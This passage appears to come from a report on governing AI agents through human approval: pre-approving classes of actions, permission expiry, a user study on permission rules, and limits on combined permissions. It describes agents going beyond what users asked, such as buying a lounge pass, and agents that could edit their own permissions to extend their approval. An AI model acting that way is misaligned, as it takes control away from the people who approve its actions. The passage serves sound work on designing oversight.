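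If the same curve held for the reviewer in the table, they would catch about 32% of the harmful actions among 450 approvals, 57% among 150, and 94% among 70 items. But the class approach may not be the safest, because the reviewer never sees most of the pre-approved actions. Among the 150 riskier actions, it would stop more harm than the threshold only if about three in five of the harmful ones fell among the 50 left for individual approval. If harmful actions were spread evenly, only one in three would. Whoever defines the classes must therefore be good at separating routine cases from dangerous ones.

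*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) recommends applying outright bans first, then the list of permitted actions, and sending everything else to a person. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system that lets agents read freely and edit files in a user's project folders. Agents must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory, partly because those writes could change their own permissions. Requiring approval for such changes is a good general rule, because an agent that can edit its permissions can extend its own approval.

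In Tencent's coding assistant, another of IMDA's case studies, permission to edit files ends with the session, but permission to run a command can be permanent for a project. A permanent permission has the same weakness as an agent with no expiry date, although the assistant can request approval again if a familiar command looks suspicious.

*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) proposes giving agents more freedom as they prove reliable. The paper illustrates the idea with an email agent but does not test it. The approach fits poorly with frequent updates, because a track record applies to the version that produced it. If the vendor replaces the model, the organisation should probably return the agent to closer supervision until the new version has passed the same tests.

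### Is approving a class in advance a real decision?

A critic could say that someone who approves a class of actions has not decided on the particular action that causes harm. The head of IT never saw the faulty fix, knew nothing about the system it broke, and could not have refused it. On this view, a standing approval only attaches a person's name to decisions the agent makes.

One experiment partly supports this objection. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying an airport lounge pass. Some participants approved or blocked each action individually. Others first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing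 information, deleting things, and reading private information. The rules cut the average number of approval requests from 18 to 10.9, but people who set them blocked about 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with 60% for those who reviewed every action.

Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left the decision for later. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead under the rules, participants approved 133 when asked. Only 15 ran automatically, partly because people wrote so few "allow" rules. Every attempt to read private information was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking anything participants wanted, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. These were online volunteers with nothing at stake, and professional approvers may do better. The experiment still suggests that a rule made in advance gives little protection if it leaves the decision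 for later.

A standing approval can cover many actions by an agent. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company in IMDA's guidance, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the head of human resources issues an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expenses, and a ceiling for the total bank transfer. Secure hardware blocks anything outside those terms. The authorisation covers one payroll cycle, so the head of human resources has to decide again the following month. They don't look at every payment, but others can ask them why they chose that ceiling and those records.

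A reviewer who has 56 seconds to approve an individual action also can't give it much thought. For routine actions, one careful decision about the whole class is probably better than a hurried decision about each case. A person should still decide each time when an action is hard to undo or when nobody can describe it well in advance.

The objection is harder to answer when each action is harmless on its own. Kurtz and Krawiecka warn that a series of individually authorised steps can produce an outcome that nobody considered or approved. If an agent may refund up to $50 per customer, 1,000 refunds could cost $50,000. A daily limit of $2,000 would stop it after 40 full refunds in a day. Combinations of permissions are harder to limit. An agent allowed to read staff records and email outsiders could leak the records. The approver can ban that combination only after thinking of it, which is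 a good reason to keep the list of permissions short.

Some agents act too fast for anyone to interrupt. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that letting such a system run gives away control, so an organisation should treat the decision as irreversible and either require two people to agree beforehand or not allow it. A standing approval for a fast trading agent would then be a more serious decision than most individual approvals. The record should show both names, the limits they set and the date on which the agent stops unless they both renew the approval.
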